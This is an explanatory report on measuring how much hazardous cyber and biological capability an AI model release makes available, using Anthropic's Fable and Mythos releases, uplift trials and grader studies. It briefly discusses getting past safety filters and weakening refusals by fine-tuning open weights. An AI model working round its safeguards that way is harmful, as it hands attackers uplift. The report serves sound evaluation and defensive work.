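# Estimating How Much Hazardous Capability an AI Model Release Makes Available

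## What is being estimated, and how it differs from misuse risk

Hazardous capability is the ability to complete tasks that would materially help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. A model can have this ability even if no one uses it to cause harm. Accessible capability is the best performance on hazardous tasks that a given kind of user can get from a model release, with a given budget, at a given time. Misuse risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, what else they need to succeed, and how much damage follows.

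### One model, two releases

On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one large language model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the launch. Weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Fable is on general sale, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to users it has vetted, who at launch were a set of US organisations.

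The difference between the two is their safeguards: the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to keep users from getting hazardous help. For cybersecurity, a detector in Fable checks the model's internal activity on every request and escalates anything that looks related to hacking. A second model then helps decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worked in much the same way.

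One of Anthropic's tests shows how much the safeguards matter. The model receives 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and gets five attempts to turn each into an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to run an attacker's instructions. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98.0%. Anthropic published no such figure for Fable 5.1, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1. Fable's filters fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, and from this the company infers that Fable performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does. Yellow's *Claude Opus 4.8 Tops The Intelligence Index Yet Mythos Dominates Hacking* gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 8.8% on Firefox targets, also with safeguards off. The two percentages may come from different versions of the test, so their exact ratio may not be meaningful, but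 the gap is still very large.

The gap between Fable and Mythos nearly disappears on ordinary work. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of coding tasks. Part of that difference probably also comes from the filters, because Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks on which the filters intervened.

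The inference that Fable equals Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks also fails in some cases. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 blocked, but not to develop exploits for them. When it searches, the user gets the stronger model's own work. Enterprise customers can also buy Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans their code and suggests patches for a person to review. At least three offerings therefore use the same parameters, and a single number for "what the model can do" would not describe any of them well.

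### Elicitation and the helpful-only model

A model's test score can change with the test conditions. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, measures progress against 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, using 16 checkpoints that run from a first crash to full control. Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 checkpoints when it made one uninterrupted attempt. In a second set of runs, with the same model parameters, the test software prompted the model to keep trying when it stopped early, and the average rose to 12.61.

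Elicitation is researchers' term for anything that brings out a model's performance on a task, such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation budget is the money, computing, skill and time that a user or evaluator spends on it. Reminding the model to keep trying requires almost no budget, while further training can require a large one.

When a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the evaluator learns about its safeguards but little about its capability. Developers therefore test helpful-only models, which are versions meant not to refuse requests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot in several biological and chemical tests, including those in which experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help, because refusals would have lowered the scores. The snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed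 on a small share of the tasks, but Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

A helpful-only score approximates what a user could get from a model without refusals or other safeguards. This differs from what Mythos customers get. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive safeguards in others. The second description fits better because the model still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

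Fable and Mythos are both hosted releases, in which users reach the model only through the developer's servers. The developer can monitor traffic, change the filters and close accounts. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines, where the developer's server-side filters don't apply. Users can also change the parameters, for example by further training, which may weaken the refusals built into the model. The helpful-only score is therefore much closer to what a skilled user could obtain from an open-weight release than from a hosted one.

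### A definition

These pieces fit together in one function, A(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*). The notation is new here and not a standard of the field; it joins definitions that the literature mostly treats separately. A is the best expected score on a fixed set of hazardous tasks *T* that a user can reach, given four things:

- *r*, the release terms: what the developer offers, to whom, and behind which safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have different *r* and the same parameters.
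- *u*, the type of user: what they already know, what equipment they have, and which accounts or permissions they can get.
- *b*, the elicitation budget, as a ceiling on what they spend.
- *t*, the date, which settles what techniques people know.

Let S(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) stand for all the ways of using the release that are open to such a user on that date within that budget. Then

A(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) = max over *s* in S(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) of E[score of *s* on *T*].

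The E stands for expected value, an average over many runs, since the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Getting past a safeguard counts as a way of using a release if the user has the means to do it. For example, Fable performs about the same as Opus 4.8 on requests that trigger its filters, but a user who works to avoid the filters might do better. Anthropic calls avoiding them extremely difficult but not impossible.

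A cannot fall as *b* grows. Suppose a user's budget rises from $1,000 to $2,000. The user can still afford every method they could afford before, and may be able to afford new ones. Because A is the maximum over the affordable methods, adding methods cannot lower it. This assumes that the budget is a ceiling, so the user doesn't have to spend the extra money. It also assumes that no other part of the budget shrinks. If the user gets more money but less time, A could rise or fall.

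The same reasoning applies to *t*. While the release stays unchanged and available, the set of methods can only grow, because people learn new techniques and can still use the old ones. The tasks and scoring must also stay fixed. If software makers repair every flaw that a test uses, the real danger shrinks, but A on the old test does not.

"Unchanged and available" is a hard condition for a hosted release to meet. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filters after launch and reports that the new ones fire 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. The revision changed *r* but not the parameters. A developer who tightens the filters or shuts the service down can lower A overnight. With open weights, the developer has no comparable control over copies that people have already downloaded. This is one reason a bound set on release day may hold for one kind of release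 and fail for another.

Evaluators estimate A by trying some of the methods in S and reporting the best result, so apart from sampling error, the measured score is a floor under A. Sampling error can be large enough to matter. On a test of virology questions with images, Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After an update to the test software, the order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic treats the two models as equal for this purpose, which seems right.

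### What developers release and what people can use

It is tempting to treat *r* as the whole matter and to ask only whether a model is open or closed. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that this leaves out most of what decides the outcome. A release makes a component available. People have access to it only if they can put it to use, and that depends on three kinds of variable:

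- resourcing, meaning the hardware and money needed to run the model;
- technical usability, meaning interfaces, tools and the skill that running or adapting the model takes;
- utility, meaning whether the system suits the user's purpose, for instance whether it works in their language or accepts images.

Their worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone could download. To run it on their own premises, users needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each. That came to $200,000 for a compressed version and about $300,000 for the model at its original precision, before the cost of servers. Other companies hosted the model and charged $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. These prices are from early 2025, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that such figures fluctuate heavily, but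 only the order of magnitude matters here. A user who owned the hardware could retrain the model unobserved, while someone with a few dollars could ask the same model questions on a hosting company's terms.

In the notation above, resourcing belongs mostly to *b* and technical usability mostly to *u*. Usability can change A even when the model's parameters stay the same. If someone builds a simple chat window for a model that previously took programming to run, A rises for beginners and hardly changes for experts. Solaiman and colleagues note that easy interfaces also serve malicious people with little computer literacy. Latency, documentation and regional restrictions can have similar but smaller effects.

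Their framework covers access for both good and bad purposes, and it deliberately leaves out how well a model performs on particular tasks. Accessible capability includes task performance as well as access, so A is low when a user has high access to a weak model or cannot get a very strong model to work.

### Where a misuse model begins

A misuse model takes the next step and estimates harm. The most explicit recent account comes from the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, observe that the safety frameworks of AI companies set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and not for the risk itself. They propose to calculate the risk for one attack scenario at a time, from four factors: the number of people or groups who carry out this type of attack, the attempts each makes per year, the probability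 of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. As a simple product,

expected yearly harm = *N* × *m* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ) × *D*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *m* the attempts per attacker, each *p* the chance of passing one stage given that the earlier ones succeeded, and *D* the damage. Murray and colleagues work with ranges and simulate the result many times, so their output is a distribution: some percentage chance of more than some amount of damage.

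They first assign values to the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they choose indicators of capability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score. The experts' answers are used to convert an evaluation score into a revised *p*, or sometimes a revised *N* or *m*. The comparison with attackers who lack AI corresponds to marginal capability, which is accessible capability minus what the same user could already obtain without the release.

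A hypothetical example shows how accessible capability differs from misuse risk. Suppose 50 groups each attempt an attack four times a year, the attack has three stages with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The product of the probabilities is 0.01, so the 200 attempts produce an expected two successes and $2 million of damage a year. If a model release raises the second probability to 0.4, expected damage doubles to $4 million, even though the attackers and their intentions are the same. If the police then break up half the groups, expected damage returns to $2 million. Expected damage changed both times, but accessible capability changed only with the release.

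Murray and colleagues also quote a shorter formula from Wisakanto and co-authors (2025), which multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm results. The first term treats a capability as either present or absent. The Fable and Mythos pair suggests that this is too coarse, because the capability exists in the shared parameters, yet the two groups of users can obtain very different amounts of it.

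### Reasons for keeping the two apart

Estimates of capability and misuse risk rest on different kinds of evidence. An evaluator can run a model 250 times and count the working exploits, but no comparable experiment can count the attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI, so they use structured expert judgement, in which experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. This is reasonable, but the final damage figure mixes counts with opinions, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which part is weak. Estimating A separately lets readers check the better-tested part.

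The availability of a capability and the number of people who want to misuse it also change at different speeds. Anthropic reports a score of 88.4% on the Firefox test for Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, and 98.0% for its successor in September. Availability can jump on the day a model launches or its filters change. The number of people who want to attack a hospital's network has its own causes, and there is no reason to expect it to follow release dates. An analyst who estimates the two separately can update one without revising the other.

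Neither reason makes a capability estimate sufficient for a decision. Murray and colleagues are right that a score alone does not show how much damage to expect, and a high A for a task no attacker needs would be a poor reason to restrict a model.

### The objection that they cannot be fully separated

A may not be free of assumptions about attackers. Someone has to choose the tasks, and whether a task counts as hazardous depends on an account of how harm happens. For example, Anthropic's rules on vulnerability searches allow Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. The company reasons that attackers often lack the source code, so searches of compiled programs are more often used for attacks. An evaluator who accepts this assumption about attackers will include searches of compiled programs in *T* and may leave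 out searches of source code.

The choice of users also comes from threat scenarios. A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy such a weapon. It reaches the second, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team using it could do without one of a small number of world-leading specialists. These two descriptions of users are values of *u*. The thresholds also refer to potential for catastrophic harm, so the decision about how much capability is too much relies partly on a misuse model.

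Intentions also affect the budget. A state agency will spend more on elicitation than a bored teenager, so an evaluator who tests at one budget is guessing which of them matters. A also depends partly on the number of users. The more people try to get hazardous help from a release, the sooner someone finds a new technique and shares it, which raises A at later dates for everyone who learns of it.

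The objection is right that accessible capability is not a neutral property of a model, but it does less to undermine the separation between capability and misuse risk. Assumptions about threats determine what the evaluator measures, but once *T*, *u*, *b* and *t* are fixed, the assumptions do not affect the result. An analyst who doubles the estimated number of attackers has to recalculate expected harm, while Mythos 5.1's count of 245 exploits in 250 attempts does not change. Murray and colleagues want threat assumptions to guide evaluations in this way, since a risk model can show which stages of an attack are bottlenecks and therefore which evaluations are worth running.

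Two developers who choose different tasks or assume different users will produce estimates that nobody can compare, even if both tested carefully. An accurate estimate will also mislead if the threat model is wrong and real attackers depend on a task missing from *T*. Evaluators can limit both problems by naming the tasks and the user, and by reporting results at several budgets so that a reader with a different view of the threat can find the value that applies.

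## From test scores to help that a person can use

Testing a model on real hazardous tasks would be dangerous and often illegal, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler substitutes. They start from a path to harm, identify the steps that stop most would-be attackers, and write proxy tasks for those steps. The model attempts the tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the evaluator compares the score with human experts' scores on the same tasks. Choices at each stage can change the final number substantially.

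### Choosing the steps and building the proxies

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to name the harmful outcome, the actor, and what the actor already has. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment well, but it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. An evaluator who tests its explanations would therefore learn little about the risk from a lone individual, who lacks both, and more about the risk from a state that already has a nuclear industry. CSIS also wants evaluators to report which physical constraints and human interventions remain after the model has helped.

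A trial in biology shows how researchers turn a blocked step into a proxy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus, and measuring genetic material. Researchers commonly use this virus to carry genes into cells, and it is not known to cause disease. Each task had a numerical pass mark, so staff could judge a sample without knowing who had made it.

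These proxies were easier than the real task in some ways. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, both of which a real attacker would have to acquire. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified the DNA assembly, so a participant who passed everything would still not have carried out a whole project. In other ways the proxies were harder, because participants worked only four hours a day, could not ask another person for help, and could not study at home. The resulting errors run in both directions, and there is no simple way to correct for them.

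Written tests are further from the real task. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong and how to fix them. The questions are written in an expert's vocabulary, with the relevant facts already picked out. A beginner whose experiment has failed must first notice which facts matter, then carry out the advice by hand. Similarly, benchmarks built around pictures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, so for *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI wrote 100 tasks that use raw experimental data.

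Proxy tests in cybersecurity can be much closer to real attacks, because both happen on computers. But CSIS notes that a safe test still cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network or a real crisis.

### Expert baselines

A raw score means little until the reader knows how hard the test is. Many questions in the Virology Capabilities Test list several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones and no others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used this format with four to ten statements per question. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,024 with ten, so a score of 20% is well above chance.

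An expert baseline is the score human specialists get on the same questions given to a model. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, SecureBio gave portions of the virology test to three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. The latest models when the article was published in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

The conditions under which the experts were tested matter as much as their score. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In a working laboratory, a virologist with a failed experiment can work on the problem for days and ask colleagues for help. A model that beats this baseline has outperformed specialists who were working quickly and alone, which is still impressive but a weaker result than "better than an expert" suggests.

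Developers once used expert baselines mainly to rule out risks. If a model answered far fewer questions than a specialist, they could argue that it was unlikely to replace one. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, describes the change in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer point to low scores as reassurance. But a high score does not establish that a beginner with the model could do the work, so researchers turned to trials with people.

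### From success rates to a capability level

People making safety decisions often need one number per capability, such as "level 4 in network attacks". *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, describes a way to calculate it. The evaluator sorts the test tasks into levels of difficulty, runs each task several times and plots the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100% on easy tasks, falls on tasks of medium difficulty and ends near zero on the hardest. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

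The choice of rate can change the answer. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on five levels, with 100 attempts per level. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Difficulty level | Model A, successes per 100 | Model B, successes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 90 |
| 2 | 82 | 70 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 |
| 4 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |

Each model's level here is the highest at which it still meets the preset rate. If that rate is 10%, model A is at level 4, because it succeeds 24 times in 100 there and only 4 times in 100 at level 5. If the rate is 50%, it is at level 3. If a developer has promised extra safeguards from level 4 upwards, model A needs them at the 10% rate but not at the 50% rate, although its test results are the same.

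The preset rate also affects which model ranks higher. At a rate of 10%, model B reaches level 5 and ranks above model A, but at 50% it reaches only level 2 and ranks below. This is because model B is less reliable on easier tasks but succeeds more often on the hardest ones. Either ranking can be appropriate, depending on how failure affects the attacker. If failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, an attacker can repeat them, so a low rate is appropriate. If one failure alerts the victim or uses up scarce material, a higher rate fits better. The preset rate is therefore an assumption about attackers, and evaluators should publish the whole curve so that readers can choose a rate based on their own assumptions.

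Sampling error matters more at low rates. If a model's true success rate is 10%, 100 independent attempts will usually give a result between 4% and 16%, so a model near the threshold can score above or below it by luck. An average can also hide how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose the 100 attempts at level 4 are ten attempts at each of ten tasks. Model A's 24 successes could mean that it solves two tasks nearly every time and the others almost never, or that it solves every task about a quarter of the time. In the first case, a user who needs one of the two solved tasks gets dependable help, and everyone else gets almost none.

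The method also relies on the tasks being ranked correctly by difficulty. The ranking is usually based on what people find hard, but a model may easily complete a long task that would exhaust a person and then fail at a short one. The curve could then fall, rise and cross the line twice, leaving no single level to report. Irregular accepts that reducing the curve to one number loses information but defends doing so for practical reasons, which is fair as long as the curve stays available.

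A model's level in one skill does not by itself establish a threat. Irregular observes that an attacker can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to autonomous attacks on large company networks. If it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines, its email writing becomes part of a workable attack. An evaluator who looks at each skill level separately could miss this.

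### How far a grader can be trusted

Every success rate depends on the grader being able to recognise a success. This is easy for some tasks, such as Anthropic's Firefox test, where the grader can check whether an exploit runs. A written plan for laboratory work is much harder to grade, because one wrong detail can ruin an otherwise excellent answer and nobody can safely test the plan.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, checked two automatic graders on answers to questions about hazardous chemistry. The first was a keyword rubric. The researchers listed technical terms, such as temperatures and reagents, that appeared often in answers from a helpful-only model, and scored each answer by the number of these terms it contained. The second was a language model that compared each answer with reference answers.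 It considered three or four goals within the task at a time and judged accuracy, detail and whether the steps made sense together. The reference answers did not have to be correct, since they served only as a fixed point of comparison.

Human experts then judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more effective. The comparison grader agreed with them 88% of the time, the keyword rubric 75%, and a rule that preferred the longer answer 72%. If each pair counts once, the rubric beat the length rule by about four pairs out of 120, which is too few to show that the keywords add anything.

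In a second check, a language model inserted realistic mistakes into good answers, for instance by changing a temperature or the order of steps. The comparison grader's score fell for 50.9% of the mistakes, and the rubric score for 10.5%. If an answer contained two serious mistakes and each was caught independently at these rates, the rubric would miss both about 80% of the time and the comparison grader about 24%. These figures are only a rough guide, because natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

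Kaunismaa and colleagues also graded procedures for harmless chemicals, taken from a journal that has experts check each procedure. These contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, roughly the same as answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly weak open-weight model. Answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, contained 82%. The comparison grader ranked the sources more believably, giving the journal 4.6 points out of 8, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8.

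For scores built on keyword rubrics, the consequences are fairly serious:

- Such a score measures whether an answer mentions the right things. It overstates how much the answer would help someone who followed it, because most fatal errors cost no points.
- A comparison with human experts can come out wrong. An expert who describes a sound method in other words loses marks, so a model may appear to beat the expert because the keywords came from model answers.
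- Progress can go unrecorded. If a new model uses the same vocabulary as the old one but makes half as many fatal mistakes, its rubric score may hardly move.

In a safety test, missed progress is more worrying than overstatement. Overstatement leads to extra caution, which might seem harmless, but a developer who sees flat scores could conclude that nothing had changed.

These results apply to one kind of rubric in one field. A person grading against a detailed list of steps could do much better. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic had the consultancy Deloitte grade attack plans against such a list, and the 10.5% figure may not apply there. Evaluators could test their own graders by planting errors in a sample of answers and publishing the share that the graders catch.

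### Trials with people

A human uplift trial measures how much a language model helps people by randomly assigning them to work with or without it and comparing how well the groups do. Anthropic ran a small trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers in July 2025, it listed this trial for Anthropic and no uplift trials for the other six, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

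The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger and took place in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. After that, participants were given only goals and had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

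The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with a large drop in success, a large rise or no effect.

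Few participants finished because the work was harder than expected. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

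Other results from the same trial suggest some benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the language model group than in the comparison group. The language model group also succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the planned ones, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. A modest benefit seems most likely, but the data do not establish it.

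One explanation for the poor completion rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily get from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found a second cause in the design part of the DNA task, which participants could solve entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the language model group as having requested the correct materials, and 12 of them finished. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 had a design that could have worked.

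Overall, 12 of 56 beginners succeeded (21%), which suggests that they lacked manual skill. But among the 29 who chose a sound design, the success rate was 41%, which suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures. Those 29 may also have been more careful workers, so the whole group would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with sound designs. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and expect that new trials could find a larger benefit, which is plausible but untested.

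Trials of purely digital work find much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners tasks from eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, did the long computing tasks, usually one each. On the virology test, beginners averaged 5.1% without language models and 27.7% with them, which is above the experts' 22%.

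Zhang and colleagues write that people with language models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The gap between the odds ratio and the increase in accuracy grows as success becomes more common. If 50% of people succeed without help, multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises that to about 81%, which is about 1.6 times as high.

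The same caution applies to a result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. CSIS reports that people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. They did not have to carry out the protocol. The contrast with the physical trial suggests that writing a plan is quite different from completing the work, although the trials also differed in their models and participants.

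### Trials with newer models

All of the physical laboratory results above come from models of mid-2025. The evidence on their successors comes from tasks that end in a document or a piece of code. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic ran one uplift trial on writing virology protocols and another on planning a catastrophic biological scenario. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the results, reports that participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, about a third fewer than the 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. If one critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail, the average protocol written with Mythos Preview would still not have worked.

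This way of counting is useful because it can measure progress before anyone succeeds. A pass-or-fail score might have been zero for both models, hiding the improvement.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot with a different design and a harmless task. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot measures how much a newer release adds to an older one, but not how much either adds to working without AI. It also covers only one task and is an early test of the method. Still, measuring time could work well for proxies for hazardous tasks where nearly everyone fails or nearly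 everyone succeeds, as long as the task gives a running score.

### Why a trial and a benchmark can disagree

A trial measures what a particular group achieved on average with the model at a particular time, which is lower than accessible capability because accessible capability is a maximum. In the earlier notation, the user *u* in the laboratory trial is a beginner with four hours of training in language models, the budget *b* is eight weeks of half-days, and the date *t* is the summer of 2025. As Righetti notes in his article for METR, a trial measures the combined effect of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it.

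People using language models can score much lower than a model working alone. On one test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with language models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. The beginners could have pasted each question into that model and handed in its answer, so their accessible capability on these tests was at least as high as the model's own score, even though most of them didn't reach it. Many tried to check the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

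People sometimes also add to what a model can do alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, beginners with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This comparison is less reliable than the others because some of the questions were available online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that test early.

The copying argument works only when someone has already written down the right question. It does not apply to a person in a laboratory who does not know what has gone wrong, or to steps that need manual skill. Model scores can therefore give a useful lower bound on the help a person could get with digital tasks that have a clear question. For physical tasks, a trial is more direct evidence than a benchmark score, which is at best suggestive.

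Trials can underestimate how much help users could get from a model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image, although photographs of an experiment might have helped the model find a fault. It is unclear how much this mattered, because neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. A trial may also take place before other companies have built tools that make a new model easier to use, which may take months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

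A real attacker may also not resemble the average participant. The trial recruited ordinary students and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Someone determined to cause harm might work for a year, find a friend with laboratory experience or learn to use the models far better, but they would also have to find their own equipment and avoid attention. Averages are also a poor guide to exceptional people, and a severe attack may need only one. With four or five successes in each group, the trial cannot show whether language models help the most capable beginners more than the rest.

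Researchers can reduce some of this uncertainty by measuring people and models side by side. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour hacking contest on a university campus in which participants worked with an AI assistant while autonomous AI agents attempted the same new challenges. The organisers recorded every prompt and reply. This design can separate what a model can do on its own from what people achieve with it. Using new challenges also reduces the chance that a model has already seen the answers. Because every participant had access to the assistant, the contest does not measure uplift over working without AI.

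Time is a bigger obstacle to trials than cost. Righetti puts the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, which falls between the estimates for two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). But the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is enough time for a benchmark but far too little for an eight-week trial.

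Righetti therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks developers run on every model. Suppose models scoring 40% on a written test produce no measurable benefit in the laboratory, but models scoring 60% produce a gain of 15 percentage points in a later trial. A score of 50% would then be easier to interpret than it is today. Scores could still fail to predict the benefit if a new model helped in a way the written test does not cover, for example by watching a video of the user's work and correcting mistakes. Righetti also limits the proposal to releases that a developer can later restrict further.

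## How accessible capability grows with money and effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even for models that can take over the whole network on a larger budget.

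A test score is therefore one point on a curve of performance against budget. In the earlier notation, the curve is A(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) with only the budget *b* varying and the release, user and date fixed. The curve cannot fall as *b* grows, but a single score does not show how steeply it rises, or whether it rises at all. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, the best models succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, that length rises to about 14 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 12 hours as the longest task in the set, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, but the difference is large either way.

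### Spending before use and during use

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) distinguishes the computing power an attacker spends before using a model from the computing power spent while using it. Before use, the attacker can train the model further or improve the agent software, which gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. During use, the attacker can make more attempts or allow longer runs.

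An attacker pays for training once and benefits on every later target, but has to pay for extra attempts on each one. Suppose further training costs $1,000 and saves $10 worth of attempts per target. Someone with ten targets would lose $900, while someone with 1,000 targets would save $9,000. A test with a few dozen tasks and a small budget will therefore tend to make training look like a waste of money, even if it would save money for a group with many targets.

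### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Evaluators measure the effect of extra attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

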